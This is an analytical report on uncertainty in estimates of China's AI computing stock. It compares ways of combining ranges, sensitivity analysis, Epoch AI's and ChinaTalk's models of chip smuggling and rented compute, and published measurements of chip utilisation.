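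The normal curve is a poor choice for a share used as a divisor. If the share's 90% interval runs from 10% to 30%, about one draw in 150 falls below 5%, which puts China's stock above 11 million H100e. About one in 2,000 is negative, which would mean a negative number of chips. The mean of such a simulation never converges, because a single draw close to zero can outweigh thousands of others, but the median and the 90% interval remain stable. Frey and colleagues advise against using a normal curve for a quantity that can't be negative if the standard deviation exceeds 30% of the mean, and whole-fleet utilisation is right at that limit. They also advise against cutting off the negative part, because that changes the mean, and suggest a better-fitting curve such as the lognormal.

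A share drawn from a lognormal distribution can exceed 100%, which is impossible in reality. With these ranges, inference utilisation would do so in about 2 of every 10,000 draws, too rarely to matter.

### Simulation and the greenhouse gas parallel

Monte Carlo simulation recalculates the whole formula in every round, so large errors, divisions and odd distributions need no special treatment. When several categories share the error in the tokens-per-hour rate, the computer draws that rate once per round and uses it for all of them. Drawing it separately for each category would wrongly make the errors independent. Frey and colleagues mention running a fixed number of rounds, such as 10,000, or continuing until the ends of the interval are stable to within 1%.

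Epoch AI's model of AI developers' compute accounts for partial correlation and for doubt about what a number means, both of which the formulas handle badly. Epoch has press reports of Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025, and it draws the two figures with a correlation of 0.5, so that if one is too high the other probably is too. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but didn't make clear whether this was the power of the computing equipment alone or of the whole building, including cooling. Epoch gives the first reading a 90% chance and the second 10%, so in a tenth of the draws the model divides the power by a factor of between about 1.1 and 1.7. No single bell curve, on either scale, would describe this input. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million that stretches further down than up.

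The IPCC guidelines offer inventory compilers both methods. Approach 1 applies the quadrature rules in a spreadsheet, and Approach 2 uses Monte Carlo simulation. *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), training material from the UNFCCC, the UN body that receives the inventories, still presents the two side by side. To build an inventory, a country multiplies each activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor and adds up the results, much as Corvino's compute estimate converts tokens to chips and adds up the uses. Inventories conventionally report 95% intervals, which are somewhat wider than 90% intervals would be.

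For whole countries, the two approaches give similar answers. Frey and colleagues report that Finland's 2003 emissions were uncertain by ±16% under Approach 1 and by −14% to +15% under Approach 2. The United Kingdom's were uncertain by ±17% and −6% to +17%. The spreadsheet method, Approach 1, closely matched the upper limits from Approach 2 but did not capture the asymmetry, which arises because some very uncertain emissions cannot fall below zero.

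A smaller example in the 2019 chapter shows the effect of treating shared inputs as independent. Paciornik and colleagues estimate the methane from dairy cows' manure by multiplying five inputs for each of three storage methods, then adding the three products. Each product is uncertain by 41.5%. Approach 1 puts the uncertainty of the sum at 35.2%, while Monte Carlo simulation puts it at 37.2%. The number of cows, their weight and the amount of manure per cow are the same for all three storage methods, but Approach 1 treats their errors as independent. Correcting only that raises its result to 36.8% (calculated for this reference), which closes most of the gap. When the simulation also requires the shares of the three storage methods to add up to 100%, its result falls to 36.4%. The differences are small because one storage method produces 83% of the methane, which leaves little room for errors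 to cancel between methods. Corvino's inference list is more evenly spread, so a shared error matters much more there.

The parallel is also limited because much of a country's carbon dioxide comes from fuels that governments tax and count, often to within a few per cent, and no input to the Chinese compute estimate is known that well. For large uncertainties, Frey and colleagues provide a correction that assumes a lognormal distribution and changes an Approach 1 range of ±100% into one of −65% to +126%. They also say that compilers should remove known biases before using either approach, since both deal with random errors.

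### Finding the inputs that matter

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. Modellers often confuse the two. ChinaTalk's statement that the total runs from 1.9 to 5.6 million is a sensitivity result, since it shows the effect of one input.

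In a one-at-a-time test, the analyst moves a single input to its lowest and highest values while holding the rest at their central values. A tornado chart shows the results for every input as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. For Corvino's formula, the bars would be 3.7 million H100e long for whole-fleet utilisation, 1.3 million for inference utilisation and 0.45 million for enterprise use. The bars rank the inputs correctly, but their lengths overstate how much the smaller inputs contribute to the total uncertainty. Enterprise use has 8% of the combined length but only about 3% of the variance, because independent errors combine by their squares.

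A one-at-a-time test is a reasonable way to check a single doubtful input, and Epoch AI uses it for this narrower purpose. Epoch was unsure what share of Anthropic's computing power came from Trainium2, a chip made by Amazon, so it moved that share from 20% to 80%. The median estimate fell by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e, and Epoch concluded that the uncertainty in the share did not matter much.

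As a general method, the test has a serious weakness because it leaves out combinations of changes. Saltelli and colleagues explain this with a geometric argument made earlier in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. With three inputs, the possible values form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points tested lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills a quarter of one per cent of the equivalent cube, so almost all the combinations lie outside it.

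Corvino's formula gives a total of 7.7 million H100e if enterprise use is at the top of its range and both utilisation rates are at the bottom of theirs, and 1.4 million if all three are at the opposite extremes. Changing one input at a time gives a narrower range, from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The extreme combinations are unlikely if the errors are independent, but a one-at-a-time test doesn't measure how unlikely. It also doesn't show that one input can change the importance of another. Enterprise use moves the total by 0.9 million if whole-fleet utilisation is 10%, but by only 0.3 million if it is 30%.

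Saltelli and colleagues recommend global methods, which vary all the inputs together. One variance-based measure is the first-order Sobol index, the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if an analyst learned the true value of one input. To estimate it by simulation, the analyst fixes that input at one value, lets the others vary and records the average total, then repeats this for many values of the input. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the overall variance of the total. A total-order index also includes the effects that an input has only in combination with others.

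For Corvino's formula, measured in chips, the first-order indices are about 83% for whole-fleet utilisation, 12% for inference utilisation and 3% for enterprise use, under the same assumptions as in the table. The remaining 2% comes from interactions between these inputs. The indices almost match the shares of log variance because the formula is nearly linear on a log scale. Saltelli and colleagues exempt linear models from their criticism of one-at-a-time tests, so elasticities and ranges are enough to rank the inputs here. The global method would be necessary if, for example, the model had operators move idle training chips to inference when demand rose.

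Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep to the simpler test of changing one input at a time. It makes the cause of any change in the result obvious, whereas changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model or expose an error in it. They also cite the economist Edward Leamer's point that an honest calculation may produce an inconveniently wide range, which tempts analysts to narrow the ranges of their inputs until the answer looks useful.

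Even a global method can attribute variance only to the inputs that the analyst allowed to vary. The 84% share for whole-fleet utilisation depends on treating most of the inference list as exact, but OpenAI's traffic and China's official token count both suggest that the list could be far off. If the whole figure of 237,000 running H100e, and not just its enterprise part, is uncertain by a factor of two either way, the interval for the total widens to 1.3–6.2 million. Whole-fleet utilisation then accounts for 48% of the variance and running inference for 45%, so measuring utilisation would still be the most useful single step, but by a small margin.

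## Counting chips: how the ranges for four sources were added

Counting chips doesn't require a utilisation figure, the input that most affects the workload estimate. But about half of the chips in Aqib Zakaria's supply-side estimate for ChinaTalk came through channels that nobody has to report. He adds up four sources, all measured in H100e. The shares are this report's own calculations.

| Source | Median | Range | Share of total | Main evidence |
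|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | Simulations built on press reports and court cases |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | Shipment estimates and company reports |
| Remote access (chips rented abroad) | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | A simulation built on known data-centre projects |
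| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% | |

(Combined intervals below are calculations for this reference from the published figures, unless the text credits them to a source.)

### What the four figures rest on

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies. The figures come from Epoch AI, which infers sales from revenue. For AMD's Chinese-market chip, the MI308X, Epoch AI divides $390 million of disclosed sales by $12,000 per chip to get 32,500 chips. The A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold it worldwide until October 2022, so Epoch AI has to estimate China's share, which it thinks was probably 10–20%. ChinaTalk attributes most of the range for legal imports to the A100.

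ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 H20s is itself the sum of seven quarterly medians from Epoch AI's sales table. Adding the quarterly low ends and high ends separately gives a range of 1.18 to 1.89 million H20s, while treating the quarters as independent gives 1.36 to 1.67 million. The wider range is probably more accurate, because a wrong H20 price would shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

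Huawei makes 78% of the domestic compute. Epoch AI counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. It has no revenue model for Huawei and calls its chip-count ranges "relatively unprincipled". It also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be wrong. Nine smaller makers supply the rest, from Alibaba's T-Head, with 470,000 fairly weak chips worth 70,500 H100e, down to Biren, with 12,000. ChinaTalk leaves out a few companies, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, that have shipped at least 10,000 chips each but publish no usable specifications. It attributes the width of the domestic range mainly to the conversion to H100e, especially for Huawei's chips.

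Zakaria calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He gave each known project a range of possible sizes and simulated the total. The most uncertain project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and tender documents gave him some idea of what Chinese firms rent in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. A few sites, such as one used by INF Tech, have confirmed chip counts and therefore narrow ranges. ChinaTalk doesn't give a probability for the overall range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, so treating it as a 90% interval is an assumption.

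The smuggling figure combines estimates for two years from two different models. The 2024 estimate of 140,000 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The 2025 estimate of 312,000 is ChinaTalk's own.

### Four low ends and four high ends

The low ends of the four ranges add up to 1,748,500 H100e and the high ends to 4,815,000. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The article doesn't explain how Zakaria combined the ranges, but he evidently added the ends. He did the same within the smuggling category, where 17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500 and 780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000.

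Adding the low ends together and the high ends together is right only if the errors in all four estimates are fully correlated. China's total would be as low as 1.75 million if ChinaTalk had overestimated each of legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented compute by enough to put the true value at the bottom of its range. If the four errors are independent, the chance that every true value lies below its low end is 1 in 160,000. Other combinations of errors could also bring the total that low, but they are rare too.

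If the errors are independent, the distances from the medians to the ends of the ranges combine in quadrature. The distances to the low ends are 65,000, 258,500, 344,000 and 426,000, which combine to 609,000. The distances to the high ends are 110,000, 893,000, 196,000 and 774,000, which combine to 1.2 million. This gives an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million for the total. Assuming independence, the published interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million is closer to a 99% interval than to a 90% one.

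This calculation also shows where further research would most narrow the interval. Smuggling and remote access account for 96% of the squared error above the median, with smuggling the larger of the two. Below the median, remote access accounts for about half, domestic chips for a third and smuggling for most of the rest. Legal imports account for about 1% on each side, so a perfect count of every chip that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to China would leave the interval almost unchanged.

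### Which errors go together

The errors in the smuggling and remote access estimates are the most likely to share a cause. Both figures depend on how hard Chinese companies tried to get Nvidia's best chips and how closely anyone was monitoring those efforts. Both also include an analyst's allowance for undiscovered activity, and the analyst may be too cautious or too suspicious in general, which would skew both figures in the same direction. The estimates for legal imports and domestic chips rest on different evidence, and a mistake about A100 sales in 2021 is little reason to expect one about Huawei's output in 2025.

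Substitution between sources would have the opposite effect, making the interval narrower than under independence. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, for example, Chinese companies had more reason to smuggle chips. If companies wanted a certain amount of compute and got it from whatever source they could, an analyst who overestimates Huawei's output has probably underestimated what they smuggled or rented, so the errors would partly cancel.

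But this argument holds only if companies stop buying chips once they have enough, and there is little sign that they do. Grunewald and Fist quote the founder of DeepSeek, who said in September 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. If companies took whatever they could get from every source, a shortfall in one would have had little effect on how many chips they got from the others.

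| Assumption about the errors | Approximate 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| All four move together (ChinaTalk's method) | 1.8–4.8 |
| Smuggling and remote access move together, the rest are independent | 2.1–4.5 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.3 | 2.1–4.3 |
| All four are independent | 2.2–4.0 |
| Smuggling and remote access have a correlation of −0.3, the rest are independent | 2.3–3.9 |

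The second and third rows seem the most plausible. Both raise the low end to 2.1 million, so ChinaTalk's own ranges support a higher minimum than it published.

Counting a chip twice raises the total without making it any less certain. If a cloud company in Southeast Asia rents chips to Chinese customers, they count as remote access, and if it later ships them to China, they also count as smuggled. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. An analyst who counted all its purchases as rentable and the missing 50,000 as smuggled would count those 50,000 twice. The legal category is overstated by much less, because Epoch AI credits all H20s to China although Nvidia sold about $500 million worth elsewhere. At $12,000 a chip, those sales come to roughly 6,000 H100e.

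### Vendors times volumes

Most of the uncertainty about smuggling in 2024 comes from multiplying two estimates by Grunewald and Fist: how many vendors sold banned chips in China and how many chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces themselves and found 132 listings. They judged that the true number of vendors could be half or double 70, and set a 90% interval of 38 to 150. They assume each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. On a log scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips a year each, which gives a total of 118,000 chips (calculated for this reference).

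Grunewald and Fist consider a second route, in which smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front. One to ten such companies would each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40–99% of them to China. They give a 75% chance that only the vendor route mattered in 2024 and a 20% chance that both did. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that this whole picture is wrong, which they represent as random noise. The resulting median is about 140,000 chips.

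The number of chips per vendor accounts for about 86% of the log variance in the vendor route (calculated for this reference), so a better count of vendors would barely narrow the estimate. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would have sold only 14,000 chips. Their estimate is higher because the same reports describe single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger smugglers may avoid reporters. That is reasonable, but it means the median depends mostly on sales that nobody has observed. In October 2023 they had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips, assuming a concerted smuggling effort, and their later figure is eleven times as high.

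ChinaTalk then counts the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would pick the best chips available. Epoch AI says about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, and converts the CNAS median to 103,000 H100e. That figure would lower ChinaTalk's smuggling total to about 415,000.

### One indictment

Zakaria adapted the CNAS simulation for 2025 to account for the H20 restrictions, the arrival of the more powerful Blackwell chips and a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in one quarter.

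In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed the charges announced in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The case concerned servers built with Nvidia's chips by Supermicro, an American company. In response, Zakaria raised the lower bound on smuggling in his model, which increased his median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

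The change adds only 72,000 H100e to the national total, or about 2.6%, but it suggests that the first version of the model allowed too little for hidden smuggling. Any diverted servers had left the supply chain before the indictment, and a model that allows for undiscovered smuggling should already include some cases like this. News of one should raise the smuggling estimate only if the case is bigger than the model led its author to expect, and here the estimate rose by 30%. The revised version may still allow too little, since the top of its interval for 2025 is 3.2 times the bottom, compared with 6.8 times in Epoch AI's later estimate for the same year.

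### From known cases to all cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published later in April, estimates smuggling in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a buyer in China, which it calls resale. Counting at either point should give about the same number.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve alleged cases, which total 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up 89% of the compute: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. Epoch AI discounts both. The Supermicro indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25–2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is investigative reporting, the range is zero to 50,000 chips. Epoch AI then applies a general discount for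 false or exaggerated allegations, with a median accuracy of 80%, and finally divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light.

With middle values throughout, the steps are (calculated for this reference):

- Supermicro 106,000 + Megaspeed 55,500 + ten smaller cases 30,000 = about 191,000 H100e
- 191,000 × 80% accuracy = 153,000
- 153,000 ÷ 24.5% detection = about 625,000

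Epoch AI's full simulation gives a somewhat lower median, about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate has a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10–80%. Dividing the known cases by this rate multiplies them by 4 at the median, 10 at the low end and 1.25 at the high end. A footnote instead gives the interval as 10–60%. The simulation probably used that interval, since the footnote's median of 24.5% is the log-scale midpoint of 10% and 60%. Even with the narrower interval, the detection rate accounts for about two-thirds of the log variance in the diversion estimate (calculated for this reference).

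There is no direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI drew on studies of other crimes, which suggest that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than smuggled drugs, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. The model also applies the same rate to cases of every size. If billion-dollar schemes are much more likely to be detected than small ones, the model shouldn't multiply the number of chips in the Supermicro case by the same factor as the number in a case where a broker moved 2,000.

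The multiplier also makes the estimate very sensitive to each large case. Without the Supermicro case, the steps above would give about 280,000 H100e, so adding it at a fixed detection rate more than doubles the estimate. An analyst who took the indictment as a sign that detection was better than expected would have raised the estimate by less, and the evidence doesn't settle which approach is right.

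Double counting is magnified in the same way. In April, Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because Megaspeed did not appear to be the front company in the indictment. In December, prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in those servers, the estimate above would fall by about 180,000 H100e, though the overlap may be much smaller. New cases would raise the estimate. Taiwan has since charged nine people over exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports.

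### Vendors, periods and shared shocks

The resale estimate follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI keeps the interval of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer vendor counts. It also keeps the range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor, as a 95% interval.

The uncertainty in the total depends heavily on how the simulation uses that second range. Suppose there are 75 vendors. If the simulation draws one average volume per round and applies it to every vendor, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 either way. If it draws a separate volume for each vendor, high and low draws largely cancel out, and the standard deviation is only 16% of the total (both figures were calculated for this reference). Epoch AI considers the first result unrealistically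 wide and the second unrealistically narrow, so its model varies each vendor's volume individually and also applies a market-wide shock, a random factor that raises or lowers all vendors' sales together.

Splitting 2025 into periods caused the same problem. Epoch AI modelled the months before, during and after the H20 ban separately because some very large dealers were active during the ban. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. The model therefore allows volumes of up to 40,000 chips a year per vendor during the ban. But the three periods were drawn independently, so high and low draws partly cancelled out. This made the range for 2025 artificially narrow compared with 2024, which had only one draw.

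To correct this, Epoch AI multiplies all three periods of 2025 by the same random factor. Its log standard deviation is 0.5, so in about two rounds out of three it lies between 0.6 and 1.65. Epoch AI chose that size to make the relative spread for 2025 match 2024's. The width of the 2025 estimate therefore depends partly on a sensible but unmeasured assumption that the two years should be about equally uncertain.

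Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without using these vendors. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of the chips go through intermediaries, with a 90% interval of 57–96%, and scales up its estimate accordingly. The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two estimates

Epoch AI averages the draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its cases include specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

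That median is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging draws from such distributions pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors, and they share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale list, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report came from the Supermicro scheme. A more cautious blend would take each draw from one estimate or the other instead of averaging draws from both, which would leave the interval about as wide as the originals.

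Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e for smuggled chips with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise the national total to about 3.05 million. Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

### Why two years do not simply add

Epoch AI also gives separate estimates for 2024 and 2025, so simple addition can be compared with a simulation. The "added" column was calculated for this reference.

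| H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Two years added | Epoch AI's simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 64,000 | 189,000 | 253,000 | 294,000 |
| Median | 159,000 | 480,000 | 639,000 | 663,000 |
| High end | 419,000 | 1,289,000 | 1,708,000 | 1,593,000 |

The simulated interval is narrower than the added one at both ends because a very low value for 2024 does not always come with a very low value for 2025. If the two years were independent, the interval would be narrower still, at roughly 310,000 to 1.48 million. A correlation of about 0.3 between the years comes close to Epoch AI's result. The independent interval and the correlation were both calculated for this reference, using lognormal distributions.

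The simulated median is 24,000 higher than the sum of the medians because medians, unlike means, do not always add exactly. Suppose each of two sources supplied 100, 200 or 400 chips, with equal probability. Each median is 200, so the medians add up to 400. But the nine equally likely totals are 200, 300, 300, 400, 500, 500, 600, 600 and 800, and their median is 500, because a high value from either source raises the total by more than a low value reduces it.

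Epoch AI also tried adding the CNAS estimate for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025, in numbers of chips. The combined median was 378,000, higher than the 352,000 obtained by adding the separate medians of 136,000 and 216,000. The combined interval ran from 191,000 to just over 1 million, narrower than the 140,000 to 1.16 million obtained by adding the lower and upper ends of the two intervals.

ChinaTalk's smuggling range is therefore too wide even before Zakaria adds it to the other three, unless the errors for the two years are perfectly correlated. If those errors are independent, the range narrows from 193,500–1,345,000 to about 270,000–1,140,000. If the four sources are also independent of each other, the national range becomes 2.3–3.9 million. The central figure of 2.8 million is a sum of medians, and smuggling and remote access both have long upper tails, so the median total in ChinaTalk's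 model is probably a few per cent higher.

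## Measured utilisation of AI chips and what it does to the total

Nick Corvino's workload count for ChinaTalk divides by utilisation twice, at 55% and then at 20%, and the second division has more influence on the total than anything else in it. He based both numbers on conversations and on what he calls the "common wisdom". There are real measurements, but they measure several different things, and few of them fit his formula as they stand. (Totals below that put other inputs into his formula are calculations for this reference.)

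### One cluster, seven percentages

In a hypothetical example, a company has bought 1,000 identical chips. It has installed 800 of them in a hall with room for 1,600, and the other 200 are still in boxes. Customers have rented 600 of the installed chips. On average, 300 of those are processing something at any given moment, and while they work they run at 20% of the operations per second listed on their specification sheet.

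| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data centre occupied (the rack-up rate) | 800 / 1,600 | 50% |
| Share of acquired chips deployed | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Share of deployed chips allocated to customers | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Share of the time that an allocated chip is busy | 300 / 600 | 50% |
| Share of deployed chips busy (inference utilisation, if they all serve users) | 300 / 800 | 38% |
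| Share of all acquired chips busy (whole-fleet utilisation) | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Share of peak operations achieved by a busy chip | given | 20% |

A journalist could call any of these "the utilisation rate". An analyst has to divide the 300 busy chips by 30% to get back to the 1,000 acquired. Dividing the 800 deployed chips by 30% would give 2,667, which is far too many because the 800 already include 500 idle ones.

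Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic operations that it actually performs (a FLOP is one such operation). It is low even on a busy chip, which spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. This measure does not belong in Corvino's formula, because his rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour is already meant to describe the output of a working chip. An analyst who used a model FLOP utilisation of 10% as inference utilisation would put China's stock at 12.5 million H100e. Corvino may have made the same mistake to a lesser degree, since ChinaTalk lists time spent waiting for memory among the reasons for the 55% utilisation figure.

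Some Chinese operators want the industry to report these measures separately. At a conference in November 2026, Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication proposed rates for rack-up, allocation and effective utilisation. He pointed out that a racked and allocated chip may still not be steadily completing useful tasks, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. He gave no figures for any of the rates.

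### How many acquired chips are deployed

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running (90% interval 55–88%), as were 74% of Meta's (62–91%). These estimates come from a model that assumes chips take 1.5 to 6 months to go from sale to operation and applies that delay to each company's purchases. The faster a company is buying chips, the larger the share that is not yet running.

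Epoch AI says that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. Its best reference is CoreWeave, an American cloud company that disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once, as when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025. Google and Meta are among the most experienced data centre builders, so a Chinese city government with its first cluster would probably take longer. Epoch AI does not estimate how heavily the chips are used after they go live, and CoreWeave's disclosure doesn't cover that either.

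The 71.4% figure that China's industry ministry published for the end of June 2026 measures how full the racks are in computing facilities of every kind, including those with no AI chips. Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), uses the term 上架率, the rack-up rate, but in English the agency called it the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities". A server in a rack may be idle. An analyst who followed the English wording and used 71.4% as whole-fleet utilisation would cut Corvino's total from 2.8 million to 780,000.

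### Measurements of chips at work

The best Chinese measurement comes from Alibaba's cloud business. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied its model marketplace, where customers can call thousands of AI models. Most of those models get few requests, but each needs chips ready in case one arrives. In a sample covering 779 models, which lasted one hour according to Xiang and colleagues' slides, 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests and tied up 17.7% of about 30,000 chips.

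To fix this, they let several models share a chip, switching between them mid-response if necessary. They recorded chip utilisation over 70 hours. Before the change, the least busy instance (one running copy of a model on its own chips) averaged 13.3% and the busiest 33.9%. Afterwards, average utilisation was 48.1%, and the 47 models in the trial needed 213 H20s instead of 1,192.

These figures are not quite consistent. At 48.1% utilisation, 213 chips are equivalent to about 102 busy ones, which is only 8.6% of the original 1,192 and below the utilisation of even the least busy instance (calculated for this reference). Traffic may have differed between the two periods. The usual software counter also counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if the program uses little of the chip, so the same work can take up less "busy" time after it is packed more tightly.

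The trial covered only rarely used models, whose chips sit idle the most. Alibaba reserved 17.7% of the marketplace's chips for such models. If those chips were busy about 24% of the time, the midpoint of the two earlier averages, the rest would have to be busy about 62% of the time for the marketplace to average Corvino's 55% (calculated for this reference). That is possible, but Alibaba also keeps spare chips for its popular models because their traffic comes in bursts.

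DeepSeek published figures on its own traffic from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025. According to the text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company's V3 and R1 models occupied 278 servers at peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800s in each. The average is 82% of the peak. At night DeepSeek moved the spare servers to research and training, which freed an average of about 410 chips (the 82% and 410 figures were calculated for this reference).

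This 82% is not directly comparable with Corvino's 55%, because it counts a server as occupied if DeepSeek had assigned it to inference, even if its chips were idle. The sample also covers a single day at a single company, about a month after R1 had made the company famous. But it does confirm that operators use the same chips for inference and training, and Corvino's formula counts such chips twice. A large training run needs the same chips for weeks, so not all training can run on spare night-time capacity.

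DeepSeek's numbers also allow a rough calculation of the share of peak operations its chips achieved (the steps are calculated for this reference):

- The models received 608 billion input tokens. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 342 billion of them, which left 266 billion to compute.
- They produced about 168 billion output tokens. This follows from the average number of servers and the speeds in DeepSeek's *open infra index*, which are 73,700 input or 14,800 output tokens per second per server.
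- Each token takes about 74 billion operations, two for each of the 37 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) that V3 uses at a time, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). For 434 billion tokens, that makes 3.2 × 10²² operations.
- The 1,814 chips in use on average could have done 3.1 × 10²³ in a day, at the H800's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second given in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025).

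The chips therefore achieved about 10% of their peak, or slightly more, since the calculation leaves out some smaller operations. Utilisation is higher in training. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 achieved about 17% of peak (calculated for this reference from its published tokens and chip-hours, at about six operations per parameter for each token). The 17% doesn't contradict the 80% that Corvino assumes for training clusters while they are active, because the cluster may have been busy nearly all the time.

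Cloud companies outside China also keep spare chips. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts demand for language models and moves capacity between regions to match. In a test on a week of real traffic, with more than 10 million requests, the system did the same work with 25% fewer chip-hours, so at least a quarter of the original hours were unnecessary. The test doesn't show how busy the remaining chips were, and a cloud company with different customers might have more or less spare capacity.

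Corvino's 55% is a reasonable guess given these studies, but none of them confirms it. Using Alibaba's 48.1% would raise his total to 3.1 million, and DeepSeek's 82% would lower it to 2.1 million. Using the rates for Alibaba's rarely used models before sharing, about 24%, would raise it to 5.7 million, but that assumes all of China's inference is as inefficient as the least popular models in one marketplace.

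### Reports of empty data centres

The evidence for very low utilisation in China comes mostly from journalism. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reported that some data centres in western China had utilisation as low as 20–30%, against a policy goal of more than 60%. Local officials had built them where electricity was cheap, but the sites lacked fast connections, skilled staff and nearby customers.

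The 20–30% range may come from a Reuters story of July 2025, which Developing Telecoms summarised with the same numbers. According to that summary, China had licensed at least 7,000 data centres since 2022, so the story can't be only about AI chips. Neither account defines utilisation. Both say "as low as" 20–30%, so the range describes the least-used sites and should not be used as a national average.

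Corvino's 20% may instead come from the claim that 80% of China's new AI capacity was idle. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* attributes this claim to MIT Technology Review, which reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources remained unused after local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators rushed to launch more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. The 80% is again an upper limit, and it excludes older capacity and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino names no source for his range, so we can't tell whether he had this claim in mind.

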